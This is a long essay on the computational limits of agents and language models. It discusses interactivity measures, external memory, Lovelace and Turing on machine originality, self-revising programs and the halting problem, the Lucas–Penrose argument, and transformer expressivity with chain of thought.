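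More capacity always allows more interactivity, and every agent has to use its capacity sparingly. But the upper limit on interactivity seems to need an assumption that the theorem doesn't mention. Suppose that an outside source transmits the same million random bits twice, while a tiny machine copies each bit from its input to its output. When the repeat begins, the machine's future takes about a million bits to describe from scratch, but very few given its past. Its interactivity is therefore about a million bits, although it has almost no memory. The proof excludes this case by assuming that the automaton generates its own behaviour, but the definition of behaviour includes the inputs. The assumption holds when an agent's only inputs are its own earlier outputs.

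Lewandowski and colleagues also suggest that interactivity measures a capability for continually adaptive behaviour, a thesis they describe as speculative. The machine that plays back its recording is a difficult case for this thesis because it scores well on interactivity without adapting to anything.

No program can compute K in general, so a practical version of the measure uses prediction errors instead. The agent includes a predictor that forecasts its coming inputs and outputs. Over the next few steps, one copy of the predictor is frozen while another keeps learning. The agent's score is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's. If the frozen copy's squared errors are 4, 5 and 6 and the learning copy's are 4, 2 and 1, the score is 15 − 7 = 8. A high score means that the agent is doing things it can predict only by continuing to learn.

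An agent that stops learning therefore does worse. If the predictor stops learning, the two copies make the same errors and the score is zero. If the policy stops changing and there is no outside input, the actions settle into a sequence that the predictor can learn completely, and then further learning gains nothing. This result depends heavily on the choice of goal, because the score is defined as the benefit of learning. An agent that only has to keep a room at 20 degrees may do well with a fixed policy. Also, in the automata version of the proof, "stops learning" means that the internal state stops changing altogether, so a language-model agent with fixed weights that keeps taking notes has not stopped learning in that sense.

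In the experiment, the agent's only input is its own previous action, a list of 1,000 numbers. A policy network turns this into the next action, and a linear predictor learns to forecast what is coming. At each step the program does the following:

1. It runs the policy forward for ten imagined actions.
2. It compares the errors of the frozen and learning predictors over those ten actions, and adjusts the policy to widen the gap.
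3. It takes one real action and updates the predictor.

Lewandowski and colleagues tested deep linear and deep nonlinear policy networks with up to four layers. Apart from a final rescaling, the linear networks only multiply and add, so their layers together amount to a single linear function. The nonlinear networks also apply ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and lets them represent a much wider range of functions. Even so, the nonlinear policy's interactivity collapsed, and its actions had no structure that the predictor could learn. The linear policy sustained its interactivity. Its actions formed a wave that changed over time, which a fixed linear predictor could follow briefly but only a learning one could follow throughout. Widening the linear network raised its interactivity slightly, while adding layers raised it a lot and produced larger oscillations.

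I would not (as a designer might be tempted to) read this as a reason to prefer linear networks.

Training the policy means working back through ten rounds of the predictor's learning, which makes a four-layer network behave like a 40-layer one. Lewandowski and colleagues accept that the resulting instability may explain part of the gap. The predictor was also linear in every run, which may have favoured the linear policy. They speculate that an agent that sustains a certain level of interactivity can learn any behaviour whose interactivity is no higher. Their own result makes that doubtful, because no fixed linear function can compute even "one or the other but not both".

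### Surroundings that serve as memory

The one-bit delivery robot can deliver to all four rooms if it can carry the parcel on either the left or the right of its tray, because the parcel's position stores a second bit. *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of external memory in reinforcement learning.

They define an artifact as an observation that guarantees that a different observation occurred earlier. If Alice folds down the corner of a page whenever she stops reading, and nobody else touches the book, then she can infer from a folded page that she saw that page unfolded before. In symbols, o is an artifact of o′ if P(o′ occurred earlier | o occurs now) = 1.

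Their reduction theorem concerns a history H that contains m observations, at least one of which is an artifact of another. There is then a shorter history H′, with m − 1 observations, such that

I(next observation; H) = I(next observation; H′)

Here I is mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The proof removes from H the observation that the artifact guarantees, leaving H′. The information H gives about the next observation equals the information H′ gives plus whatever the removed observation adds to H′. The removed observation adds nothing, because the artifact is still in H′ and determines what that observation was. The proof assumes that the artifact also determines when it happened. If several artifacts guarantee different observations, several observations can be removed.

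To test whether this saves memory in practice, Martin and colleagues built a 13 by 13 grid of cells. Each cell displays an 8 by 8 pattern of black and white pixels, about 10 per cent of them black. The agent can see at most the 3 by 3 block of cells around it, or 576 pixels. It cannot see the walls, its own position or the goal. Reaching the goal earns 1 point and sends the agent back to the start, so its total reward is the number of times it reached the goal.

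The simpler agents estimate the value of each of the four moves as a weighted sum of pixels, with 16, 64, 256, 400 or 576 weights per move. Martin and colleagues count the weights as the agent's memory. In some runs the floor showed only noise, and in others it also showed a path or other marks. The table gives the average total reward over 30 runs.

| What the floor shows | 16 weights | 64 | 256 | 400 | 576 |
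| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No path | 184 | 1,921 | 6,842 | 6,434 | 7,784 |
| Shortest path to the goal | 6,467 | 6,969 | 9,697 | 9,272 | 9,514 |
| Path 8 steps longer | 553 | 2,655 | 8,896 | 8,874 | 9,258 |
| Path that veers away from the goal | 335 | 3,134 | 7,346 | 9,143 | 9,553 |
| Random path | 146 | 3,900 | 8,292 | 8,102 | 9,005 |
| Geometric landmarks | 193 | 2,368 | 7,657 | 7,475 | 8,509 |
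| The agent's own fading trail | 250 | 2,029 | 7,599 | 7,639 | 8,085 |

Martin and colleagues test for external memory by checking whether a smaller agent with marks on the floor does at least as well as a larger agent without them. In the clearest case, an agent with 16 weights that could see the shortest path reached the goal 6,467 times, while an agent with 64 weights and no path reached it 1,921 times. They conclude that the path replaced up to 48 weights per move.

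Memory accounts for only part of that difference. An agent has one weight for each pixel it receives, so the agent with 16 weights sees only a 4 by 4 patch in the middle of its cell. With a tenth of the pixels black, that patch would be blank in nearly a fifth of the cells. Without a path, this agent may have failed because it couldn't tell where it was, which is at least as much a problem of limited vision as of memory.

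The researchers also tested DQN agents, which use a neural network. These allow a cleaner comparison because every network receives all 576 pixels, whatever its size. The effect was much smaller in these agents. A three-layer network with 16 units per layer scored 4,313 with the shortest path, and one with 32 units per layer scored 4,179 without it. The standard errors were 60 and 133, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

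In other cases the effect was weak or missing. No DQN agent passed the test with the path that veers away from the goal. The agent with 16 weights scored slightly lower with a random path than on a bare floor. When the path was a trail left by the agent itself, only the agent with 256 weights passed, by outscoring the agent with 400 weights and no path. But the 256-weight agent had also outscored the 400-weight agent on the bare floor, so the comparison somewhat overstates the trail's benefit. Martin and colleagues left DQN out of the trail experiment because it failed to learn a good policy while the floor kept changing.

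The trail most resembles memory because the agent both writes and reads the information. The other paths were there before the agent arrived and work more like signposts. Martin and colleagues take the success of these paths as a hint that reading matters more than writing when an agent learns to navigate. The experiments fit the definition of an artifact only loosely. Every run begins in the same cell, so seeing any other recognisable cell guarantees that the agent saw the starting cell earlier. By the strict definition, even the bare floor therefore seems to contain artifacts.

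Still, the agents received no reward specifically for leaving or using a trail. Martin and colleagues compare them with slime mould, which has no nervous system and finds its way partly by the trails it leaves behind. Both the mould and the program can rely partly on information stored in their surroundings.

### When other people set the memory

Whoever sets the size of a computer's memory helps determine which policy is best for it, but the formula for bounded optimality depends on the size of M, not on who chose it. The one-bit robot still adjusts its action to what it has read, as far as one bit allows. With no memory, it would use the locker whatever the number was, and would have little functional agency left. So a computer's or an animal's memory can be too small for a given degree of agency.

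Anything that lives in a world much larger than itself has to forget, so forgetting does not separate computers from animals either. How a system chooses what to forget matters more. The programmer of a language-model agent can write a rule that drops the oldest text first, or can let the model choose which notes to keep. Both agents may hold the same number of words, but the second has more control over what it will be able to do later. Notes in files extend an agent's memory much as a trail extends an animal's, but whoever controls the files can change them.

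Russell and Subramanian treat the utility function U as external to the agent, a statement of the problem that its designer wants to solve. Giving the robot more memory would not make its goal its own, just as making the thermostat more accurate would not make the thermostat's goal its own.

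## Whether a fixed program means fixed behaviour

The oldest objection to machine agency starts from the fact that somebody has to write a machine's program, however much memory it has. The objection concerns the Analytical Engine, a mechanical general-purpose computer that Charles Babbage designed but never built. Lovelace wrote in *Notes by the Translator* (1843) that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

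Lovelace wanted to head off exaggerated expectations, and her remark claims less than people often take from it. In the same note she says the engine can replace one formula with another and change its processes when a specified contingency arises. Elsewhere she stresses that nobody needs to have worked out a formula before the engine does. Her example is the Moon's motion. Astronomers had calculated about 295 coefficients for its irregularities, but only 101 agreed exactly from one calculation to another, and she expected the engine to eliminate the arithmetical errors. So people have to know which operations to order, but not what the results will be.

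In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) answered a stronger version of the objection, that a machine can never surprise us. Machines surprised him "with great frequency", usually because he had calculated carelessly or not at all. He thought people overlook this because they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. Someone can know the rules of chess, for instance, without knowing whether White can force a win.

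Surprise is weak evidence that a machine has originated something, because it depends on what the observer knows; even a leaking roof can surprise its owner. Turing expected his critic to say that the surprise came from a creative act in the observer's mind, and replied that this would be equally true when a person or a book surprises us. That reply is fair, but it does not show that the machine contributed anything of its own. Turing makes a stronger point when he asks who can be certain that his own "original work" did not simply grow from what his teachers had planted. If originating something means owing nothing to earlier instruction, people may not originate anything either.

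Turing also proposed making a machine that learns, by writing a program to imitate a child's mind, which would be simpler than imitating an adult's, and then educating it. Rewards would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishments less likely. He had tried this on a small scale, but did not consider the experiment really successful. The teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the machine, whereas someone programming an ordinary calculation tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

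Turing acknowledged that a learning machine sounds paradoxical, because its rules of operation should describe how it will react whatever happens to it, and so should never change. He answered that those rules do stay fixed, and that learning changes only lesser rules that have an "ephemeral validity". He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, under which laws are passed and repealed.

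### A rule that rewrites another rule

A very small machine is enough to separate the two kinds of rule. It has three memory cells and a fixed interpreter, which does the following:

1. Read the next letter of the input, and stop if there are none left.
2. Find the rule for that letter in memory.
3. Carry out the instruction in that cell.
4. Return to step 1.

The input is A A B A A.

| Cell | Before | After |
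| --- | --- | --- |
| 1: rule for A | Add 1 to the total | Double the total |
| 2: rule for B | Write "Double the total" into cell 1 | Write "Double the total" into cell 1 |
| 3: total | 0 | 8 |

The first two As bring the total to 1 and then 2. The B leaves the total unchanged but overwrites the rule for A, so the last two As each double the total, to 4 and then 8. Under the original rule, four As would have given 4.

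An instruction in the machine's own memory has changed how it responds to the letter A. The interpreter's four steps and the list of instructions it can carry out have not changed. If cell 1 contained "play a chord", nothing would happen, because that instruction is not on the list. The list can be very short without limiting what the machine can compute. Given unlimited memory, instructions for adding 1, subtracting 1 and jumping to another instruction when a number is zero are enough to build any program.

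The rule for B is the same before and after, but it could also write a new instruction into cell 2, so that the next B did something else. The machine would then have changed the rule it uses to change rules. Turing's comparison with the Constitution holds here too, since the article that governs amendments can itself be amended. The comparison fails for the circuits, which carry out the interpreter's cycle and which no program can change.

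We could also describe the same machine with a rule that never changes: if a B has arrived, double the total at each A; otherwise add 1. This program gives the same answer as the self-modifying version for every input, and only has to store whether a B has arrived. Every self-modifying program has a fixed equivalent, because the interpreter is itself a fixed program that treats the rules as data. Self-modification may make a program shorter, faster or easier to extend, but it doesn't let a programmer compute anything that a fixed program couldn't.

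A deterministic program has fixed behaviour in one sense: the same memory and the same input always lead to the same result. A A B A A will leave 8 in cell 3 every time. But the machine can still respond to A differently at different times, and the programmer need not have chosen each response. In the example, the programmer chose the later response to A by putting "Double the total" in cell 2. If we add a rule for C that copies the next item of the input into cell 1, the new rule for A comes from whoever or whatever supplies the input. A longer program could try out many candidate rules, compare their results with some target and keep the best one. The programmer might never have thought of that rule, despite having written the test that selected it.

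Lovelace's remark is still true of that longer program, in the sense that somebody knew how to order the machine to search. But the machine could still do things its programmer didn't have in mind.

### How far self-revision can reach

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves that a program can't escape the limits on what programs can do, even if it can rewrite its rules and the rules for rewriting them. The proof mainly applies classical results about universal machines to agents that revise themselves.

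A decision task is a yes-or-no question about every natural number, such as "is n prime?". Numbers can encode texts and programs, so this covers questions about those as well. A resource, A, is a source of answers that a program may consult while it runs. Formally, A is a set of numbers, and the program can ask whether any number belongs to it. Then

C(A) = {D : D ≤_T A}

is the set of all decision tasks D that some program can decide with the help of A, meaning that the program always stops and always gives the right answer. If A is the set of prime numbers, C(A) contains nothing that an unaided program could not decide, because a program can test for primes by itself.

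Lu describes a self-improving agent by its complete state, which includes the part that solves problems, its memory and stored data, the procedures that train and evaluate it, and its improver, the part that designs changes. At each step a transition rule turns the whole state into the next one:

s_(t+1) = T^A(s_t)

The superscript means that the transition may consult A. The transition may replace anything in the state, including the improver, as long as a program with access to A can carry out the replacement. Lu proves that if the whole process always stops with the right answer to D, then D was already in C(A). In the proof, a single fixed program simulates the transitions one at a time. The improver is part of the stored state, so this program runs whichever version is there, as the three-cell machine ran whichever rule was in cell 1. The number of revisions doesn't matter, and the process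 need not fix it in advance.

An outside resource E can extend what the agent can decide. Everything the agent can decide with both A and E lies in C(A ⊕ E), where A ⊕ E is a combined resource that answers questions about both. E adds nothing if a program could work out its answers from A. A fixed, finite body of data, such as a training set, also adds nothing, because a programmer could have written it into the program. The outside resource matters more here than the agent's sophistication. An agent that only forwards questions to E can decide E, even if E lies outside C(A). Without a new resource, a redesigned agent stays inside C(A), however sophisticated the design.

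An endless supply of new input could in principle let a machine compute more than its program could alone, and Lu counts an infinite random sequence as an extra resource. But nobody could confirm from finite evidence that a source had this power, because some program could have stored all the answers the source had given so far.

None of this limits practical improvement, because C(A) ignores time and memory. A program that needs a trillion years counts the same as one that needs a second. Lu gives the example of an agent that stores the answers it has already worked out. The range of questions it can answer quickly may grow forever, even though it could answer all of them slowly from the start.

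One of Lu's experiments shows such an improvement. A learner had to identify a hidden parity rule, as in Raz's problem, except that it could choose its questions. Twelve well-chosen questions were enough to settle the rule completely. The experiment measured how soon the answers settled what the learner would have to say about the inputs it was likely to meet. After the common inputs changed, a fixed list of questions had settled 9 per cent of cases on average over the twelve stages. A list that the program kept revising averaged 50 per cent. So revision was worth a great deal, even though both programs ended with the same complete solution. A simple method that chose questions afresh from current samples did slightly better still, at 53 per cent, and took about a tenth of the time. (The program revised only its list, by a fixed procedure, so the experiment does not show an improver improving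 itself.)

Self-revision also can't supply information that the machine can't obtain. Suppose a person chooses one of two goals for a machine, and nothing the machine can observe depends on the choice. However the machine rewrites itself, it can't reliably tell which goal the person chose. It could find out from a truthful message from that person, or from any other source that revealed the choice. Lu points out that this obstacle is unrelated to the halting problem, and that neither one shows that every useful improvement needs a human.

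### Known programs with unpredictable behaviour

The halting problem marks a boundary of C(A). No self-revising process with access to A can decide, for every program that may consult A, whether that program will stop. The reason is the same as in the ordinary case without A, where the proof in most textbooks is based on Turing's 1936 diagonal argument.

Suppose somebody has written a program called Tester, which always correctly determines whether a given program will stop on a given input. We can then write another program, called Contrary, which takes the text of a program and uses Tester to check whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. Contrary goes into an endless loop if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no.

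When Contrary is given its own text, it loops for ever if Tester predicts that it will stop, and stops if Tester predicts that it will loop for ever. Tester is wrong either way, so no program can do what we supposed Tester could do.

Even when a program is fixed and fully known, there may be no general method for predicting whether it will stop on a given input. One example is a universal machine, whose table never changes and may fit on a page. Given a description of any program and its input, the machine stops if and only if that program would stop on that input. A method for predicting whether the machine stops on every input would therefore solve the halting problem for all programs, which is impossible.

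Many programs are easy to predict, such as one that prints "hello" and stops, but even a short program can be hard to predict. For example, a few lines of code can go through the even numbers from 4 upward and stop at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Determining whether this program ever stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have been working on since 1742.

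A closed machine with fixed memory has a finite number of states, so the only barrier to predicting its behaviour is the enormous number of steps this can take. The unpredictability of actual machines therefore usually comes from limited computing resources.

Turing also gives an example of this. He had set up a program on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage, that took one sixteen-figure number and replied with another in two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the reply to any number they had not tried. Recording every reply would take about 600 million years. The difficulty came from not knowing the program, since anyone who had its text could predict any reply by running it, whereas knowing the universal machine's program is not enough to predict what the machine will do.

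A program can get further with the halting problem if it never has to declare that it has finished. It can start with the guess "will not stop", run the program in question, and change its guess to "stops" if that happens. For every program, this procedure changes its guess at most once and ends up with the right one. But while the guess is still "will not stop", nobody can tell in general whether it is final. Lu shows that if a program could always detect when its guesses had become correct, the task would already have been in C(A). A system that keeps revising its guesses for ever can therefore be right in the long run about more questions than any program can settle, although it often can't detect when it is right.

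### Undecidability as a basis for autonomy

Azadi (2025) proposes in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* that this kind of unpredictability is part of what makes a system autonomous. A process is computationally irreducible if there is no substantially quicker way to find out what it will do than to run it. According to Azadi, any truly autonomous system must be computationally irreducible, and some questions about its future must be undecidable, meaning that no program can answer them correctly in every case.

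The idea has some appeal. We can predict where a stone will land using a formula that contains nothing resembling the stone, but to predict a good chess player's next move, we might have to go through much of the same reasoning as the player. Azadi uses the term "computational sourcehood" for a similar idea, that an agent is the source of its behaviour if every accurate way of predicting that behaviour has to reproduce the essential organisation of the agent's computation. If an agent meets this condition, it is hard to say that the outcome was settled somewhere else and that the agent merely carried it out.

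Azadi's formal argument sets three conditions for autonomy. The agent must have internal states that do not depend only on its immediate inputs. It must use those states to generate actions that outside stimuli do not fully determine. It must also be able to read from and write to its environment. Azadi then argues that an agent that meets these conditions and can achieve arbitrary goals must be Turing-complete. The proof matches the agent's states to those of a universal machine and treats the environment as the machine's tape. A Turing-complete agent can run any program, so the halting problem applies to it.

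Even a thermostat that turns the heating on below 19 degrees and off above 21 seems to meet these three conditions. Between those temperatures it keeps doing whatever it was doing, so it has one bit of memory and its action depends partly on its own state. It also both senses the room and heats it. Yet nobody would expect it to run arbitrary programs. The theorem therefore depends almost entirely on the requirement that the agent can achieve arbitrary goals, since one such goal is to imitate a universal machine. A bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient is a standard case of agency, but the theorem does not apply to it because it can't achieve arbitrary goals.

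The undecidability also concerns a whole class of starting situations. No single program can correctly predict for all of them whether the agent will ever reach its goal. For one agent in one situation, the question has a definite answer, and one of two trivial programs, "print yes" and "print no", gives it, but nobody has a general way to pick the right one. This significantly limits anyone who wants to verify agents in general, but it doesn't show that a particular agent's next action is unpredictable.

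Even if every autonomous system were undecidable, it would not follow that every undecidable system is autonomous. A universal Turing machine is undecidable in this sense but pursues no goal. A storm may be impossible to forecast without simulating it in detail, yet we don't think of it as an agent.

Azadi nevertheless denies that any AI system can have genuine agency or autonomy. Azadi bases this on Jaeger's argument that algorithms are incapable of true agency, not on the theorems. An ordinary computer with enough storage can run any program, keeps internal states and can exchange information with its surroundings, so it looks like a good candidate for autonomy under the formal definition. If undecidability is what distinguishes autonomous systems, computers count as autonomous. Excluding them requires some other criterion, which the theorems do not supply.

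Azadi acknowledges that the framework often assumes unbounded resources. A finite agent in a finite environment, whether animal or computer, would be unpredictable only in practice. This kind of unpredictability comes in degrees, and many machines have a lot of it.

### Do people exceed every program?

The limits on programs would count against machines in particular if people did not share them. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that people do not, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. Both relied on Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which concerns formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules from which a program could derive theorems one after another. If such a system is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its negation) and can express elementary arithmetic, it can't prove some true statements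 about numbers.

The halting problem gives a concrete version. Suppose a program M prints claims of the form "program p never stops when given its own text" and never prints a false one. A second program, q, takes the text of any program and searches M's output for the claim that this program never stops on its own text. If q finds that claim, it stops.

If M ever printed "q never stops when given its own text", then q, when given its own text, would find the claim and stop, which would make the claim false. M prints no false claims, so it never prints this one. Therefore q searches forever and the claim is true, so we have proved something that M will never print.

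*Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism*, an essay against the possibility of artificial general intelligence, describes how Penrose's version of the argument uses this result to draw a conclusion about minds. Suppose M prints exactly the claims of this type that an ideal mathematician could prove. If the mathematician can recognise that everything M prints is true, she can follow the reasoning about q and accept a true claim that M never prints. So M does not capture her abilities, and since M could have been any program, no program does.

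The argument's weak point is its assumption that the mathematician knows M never errs. The reasoning about q proves only that if M makes no false claims, q never stops on its own text, and a program can also prove this conditional. To conclude that q never stops, she has to establish that M is reliable, and M is supposed to be a complete description of her own mathematical ability. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. The argument doesn't rule out that she is equivalent to M and therefore can't prove that M is reliable. She may find it easy to trust a short list of axioms for arithmetic, but a program that reproduced everything she could ever prove might be too long for her to check or to recognise as a description of herself.

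Penrose replied that mathematicians can find and correct their mistakes, so the argument should concern what they could in principle establish. He also held that mathematicians must recognise their methods as truth-preserving to do mathematics at all. He is partly right, since nobody would follow a proof without trusting its steps, but a mathematician can trust each step without knowing that their methods as a whole will never lead to a false result. Gottlob Frege, for example, built arithmetic on axioms that he took to be truths of logic, but in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction that followed from them.

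A program can also be built to add the statement that M is reliable to its assumptions, derive the truth about q, and then repeat the process for the resulting stronger system. The same argument produces a further truth that the extended program fails to derive, but the mathematician can derive it if she knows that the extended program is reliable too. Turing had made much the same point in 1950. He wrote that a person may enjoy a "petty triumph" over one machine but can't triumph over all of them at once. He added that no one had offered any proof that the human intellect is free of such limits, and that people often give wrong answers too.

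The essay supports Lucas and Penrose but acknowledges that their argument "hinges on strong epistemic assumptions" about ideal mathematical insight. Without those assumptions, nobody has shown that people can reliably answer some class of questions that no program can. A record of human successes would not be enough to show it, because a program could also output any finite list of correct answers. Robert Rosen, a theoretical biologist, argued that living things exceed programs in a different way, because their organisation is itself non-computable. Nobody has shown that people do better than machines on the halting problem, and people have not found a general method for solving it either.

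Even if Lucas and Penrose were right about mathematicians, the result would have little to do with agency, because kittens and bacteria act without proving theorems.

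## What a language model with fixed weights can compute

A language model with fixed weights is also a fixed program. Nearly all current models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. What such a model can compute depends on how many times the surrounding software runs it and what that software stores between runs.

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It revises these lists in a fixed number of layers, often several dozen. Each layer handles all positions at once. An operation called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from the text so far, and a small network then transforms the result. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to score every possible next token. One trip through all the layers, called a pass,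 produces one token.

A longer text gives each layer more operations to do in parallel, but it does not add layers. So the number of operations that can each build on the result of the previous one is roughly the same for a text of ten tokens as for one of a million.

### What fits into one pass

Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under the first, and the input is a list of swaps: 1 and 2, 4 and 5, 2 and 5, 1 and 3. The ball moves to cup 2, stays there, moves to cup 5 and stays there. A finite automaton with five states can track the ball through a list of any length.

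In a single pass, a transformer can't go through a long list one swap at a time, because it would run out of layers. It can save layers by combining neighbouring swaps into one rearrangement of the cups, then combining pairs of rearrangements, and so on. Ten rounds are enough for 1,000 swaps, and 20 for a million. But the number of layers is fixed, so a long enough list would need more rounds than the model can fit in one pass.

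Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer, whatever its weights, can solve only problems in TC0 in a single pass. TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with the same depth for every input length and with a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of that length. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a set number. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. They assumed that the numbers inside the transformer have a precision proportional to the logarithm of the input length. This assumption is generous, because a real model's precision is constant.

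TC0 contains addition, multiplication and sorting. Most complexity theorists believe that the game with five cups lies outside it, but nobody has proved this. The same is true of solving systems of linear equations and of checking whether a network of one-way streets has a route from one place to another.

The limit is about resources, because a very simple machine can follow the ball if it has time to take the swaps in order. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that the limit applies to inputs that are "large enough", so a transformer may solve the same problems easily when they are short. A model with 50 layers, for instance, may well have the depth to combine a million swaps. Merrill and Sabharwal trace the limit to the parallelism that makes transformers efficient to train on a huge scale, and speculate that any equally parallel architecture would have a similar limit.

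A single attention layer has a tighter limit, which Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, proved for questions that combine two facts. The prompt lists the mother of each of n people and the profession of each of n people, and then asks for the profession of John's mother. The layer has H attention heads, which are separate attention operations running side by side. Each head produces d numbers with a precision of p bits. The layer can't answer all such questions correctly if

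n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p

The left side is the number of bits needed to write down everyone's profession. The right side is the number of bits about professions that can reach the position where the answer appears, which is limited because each head adds up its information from the whole text into a few numbers. If the right side is smaller, two different lists of professions must produce the same numbers, by the pigeonhole principle. The lists differ for at least one person, who may be John's mother. With 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the limit is about 5,300 people.

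A second layer can in principle look up Helen's profession after the first has found that Helen is John's mother. But Peng and colleagues suspect that models with many layers have a similar weakness, and give examples of models that combined facts wrongly even with short lists. The model can also write "John's mother is Helen" before it answers. The next passes start from a text that contains her name, so the model only has to look up her profession.

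### Written steps

Researchers call such intermediate text a chain of thought. In the game with the cups, the model can write down the ball's position after every swap. Each pass then only has to find the latest position and the next swap, which takes the same small number of layers no matter how long the list is. A thousand swaps require about a thousand extra tokens.

How much this adds depends on how many tokens the model may write. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes this relationship for an input of n tokens.

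| Extra tokens | What one transformer pass after another can solve |
| --- | --- |
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | At most problems that need memory proportional to log n, so little or nothing is gained |
| About n | Anything a finite automaton can do, including the cups, but nothing beyond a linear bounded automaton |
| About n² | Also whether a network of one-way streets has a route between two places |
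| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in a number of steps that is some power of n |

The last class is P, which computer scientists often treat as a rough boundary for problems that a computer can solve in an acceptable time. Most of the results follow from a general relation:

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t + log n)

Here CoT(t) contains the problems that some transformer solves with t extra tokens. The left part means that t tokens are enough to imitate t steps of a Turing machine. Each token records one step, and when the imitated machine returns to a square of its tape, the transformer uses attention to find what the machine last wrote there. The right part means that a Turing machine can imitate the transformer using about t squares of tape, plus a little more to track positions in the input.

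The proof of the left part uses a slightly unusual transformer whose precision again grows with the length of the text. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises a related result by Li and colleagues, who showed that written steps also let a transformer with finite precision and few layers solve problems that would otherwise need layers in proportion to their length. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model a polynomial number of times is "likely intractable in practice". Written steps therefore remove the limit on depth, but every pass through the model still takes computation.

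### Does the cost of a pass limit an agent?

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models*, argue that the cost of running a model limits agents much more severely. For a prompt of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, they put the model's work at O(N²·d), which means that it grows no faster than N² times d. The amount does not depend on what the prompt asks. In their measurements, a small Llama model always carried out 109,243,372,873 operations on a prompt of 17 tokens, whether the prompt asked about renewable energy or contained a puzzle about numbers. (The formula describes only how the work grows. In this model d is 3,072, so N²·d is less than a million.)

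They conclude that a model can't correctly carry out a task that requires more work than this. Their theorem is that a language model, or an agent built on one, will "unavoidably hallucinate" whenever a prompt contains a task "of complexity O(n³) or higher", where n is smaller than N. They count an answer that is right by accident as a hallucination too. They also argue that a second agent can't check the first one's answer, because checking often takes as much work as the task itself.

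One of their examples is the task of listing every string of k tokens from a set of n tokens. If the tokens are a and b, and k = 3, the list has eight entries, from aaa to bbb. If k = 40, it has about a trillion, far more than N²·d for any prompt of ordinary length.

But the model runs again for every token in the list, so by the time it has written T tokens, it has done work that grows with N + T, not just N. Each entry follows from the previous one by a simple rule, much like counting in binary, so no single pass is hard. The list for k = 40 is too long to write in practice, and an ordinary program would also need a very long time and an enormous disk for it. Sikka and Sikka extend the claim to counting such strings, but this doesn't require a list. For two tokens and k = 10, the count is 2^10, or 1,024.

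Their second example, multiplying two matrices, fails even for a single pass. The school method takes n³ multiplications for two n × n matrices. A prompt that spells out their 2n² numbers has at least 2n² tokens, so N²·d is at least 4n⁴·d. The model therefore has more operations available than the task needs, though it may not have learned to use them for this purpose. The theorem they cite as proof, the time-hierarchy theorem of Hartmanis and Stearns, proves that some problems need more time than others, but not that a particular problem needs as much time as the best-known or most obvious method takes.

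Verification matters most for agents. Sikka and Sikka discuss the travelling salesperson problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through n cities. They say that to confirm a proposed trip is the shortest, an agent has to compare it with all (n − 1)!/2 possible trips, or about 10¹⁷ for 20 cities. But a method that Held and Karp published in 1962 finds the exact shortest trip through 20 cities in roughly 400 million steps, which takes a laptop seconds, by storing the best way to cover each subset of the cities. An agent with a command line can write and run this program, then compare the length of the trip it finds with the length of the proposed trip. The number of operations in a pass of the language model doesn't affect how long the program can run.

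When there are many cities, no known method is guaranteed to confirm in a reasonable time that a trip is the shortest possible. This difficulty limits every computer and every person, not just language models. Other checks are easy, such as confirming that a given trip through 20 cities is shorter than 1,000 kilometres, which takes 20 additions.

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer, escape the limit. Their first reason is that each step still has the same bounded complexity. But any computer's processor also performs only simple operations, and Merrill and Sabharwal's result shows how much a transformer gains from repeating such steps. The second reason is that models may write far fewer tokens than many tasks would need. This is a sound claim about resources. If a company caps an answer at 100,000 tokens and allows no tools,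 some tasks will not fit, and a model told to answer at once has even less room. Sikka and Sikka accept that several models working together can do more than one.

### Memory and a loop

An agent built from a language model can run for as long as someone pays for it. A model with only a bounded context window is a finite automaton, so whether the agent can carry out every program depends on what other memory it has.

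Schuurmans got round this limit with a system that closely resembles von Neumann's stored-program computer. The language model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, acts as the processor. The memory is a dictionary that pairs names with values, and one entry, "op", holds the next instruction as a prompt. In each cycle, a simple program copies that prompt, fills in any stored values it refers to, and passes it to the model. The program then searches the model's output for assignments and stores the new values, which usually include the next prompt.

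Schuurmans wrote 15 instruction prompts, one for each state of a very small universal Turing machine with two tape symbols. The prompt for state A, for example, tells the model that the machine should leave the current square unchanged and move right, then go to state B if the square contained 0 or stay in state A if it contained 1. There are at most 30 combinations of state and symbol, so anyone can test the model on all of them. If every answer is right, the whole system imitates the universal machine on any input, without any change to the weights.

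*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) reduces the model's surroundings to a queue, to address the possible objection that the surrounding program did too much of the computation by finding and replacing text. At each step, the model receives the first two symbols of the queue and produces an output. The software adds this output to the back of the queue and deletes the first symbol. This kind of system is called a Lag system and has been known since 1963.

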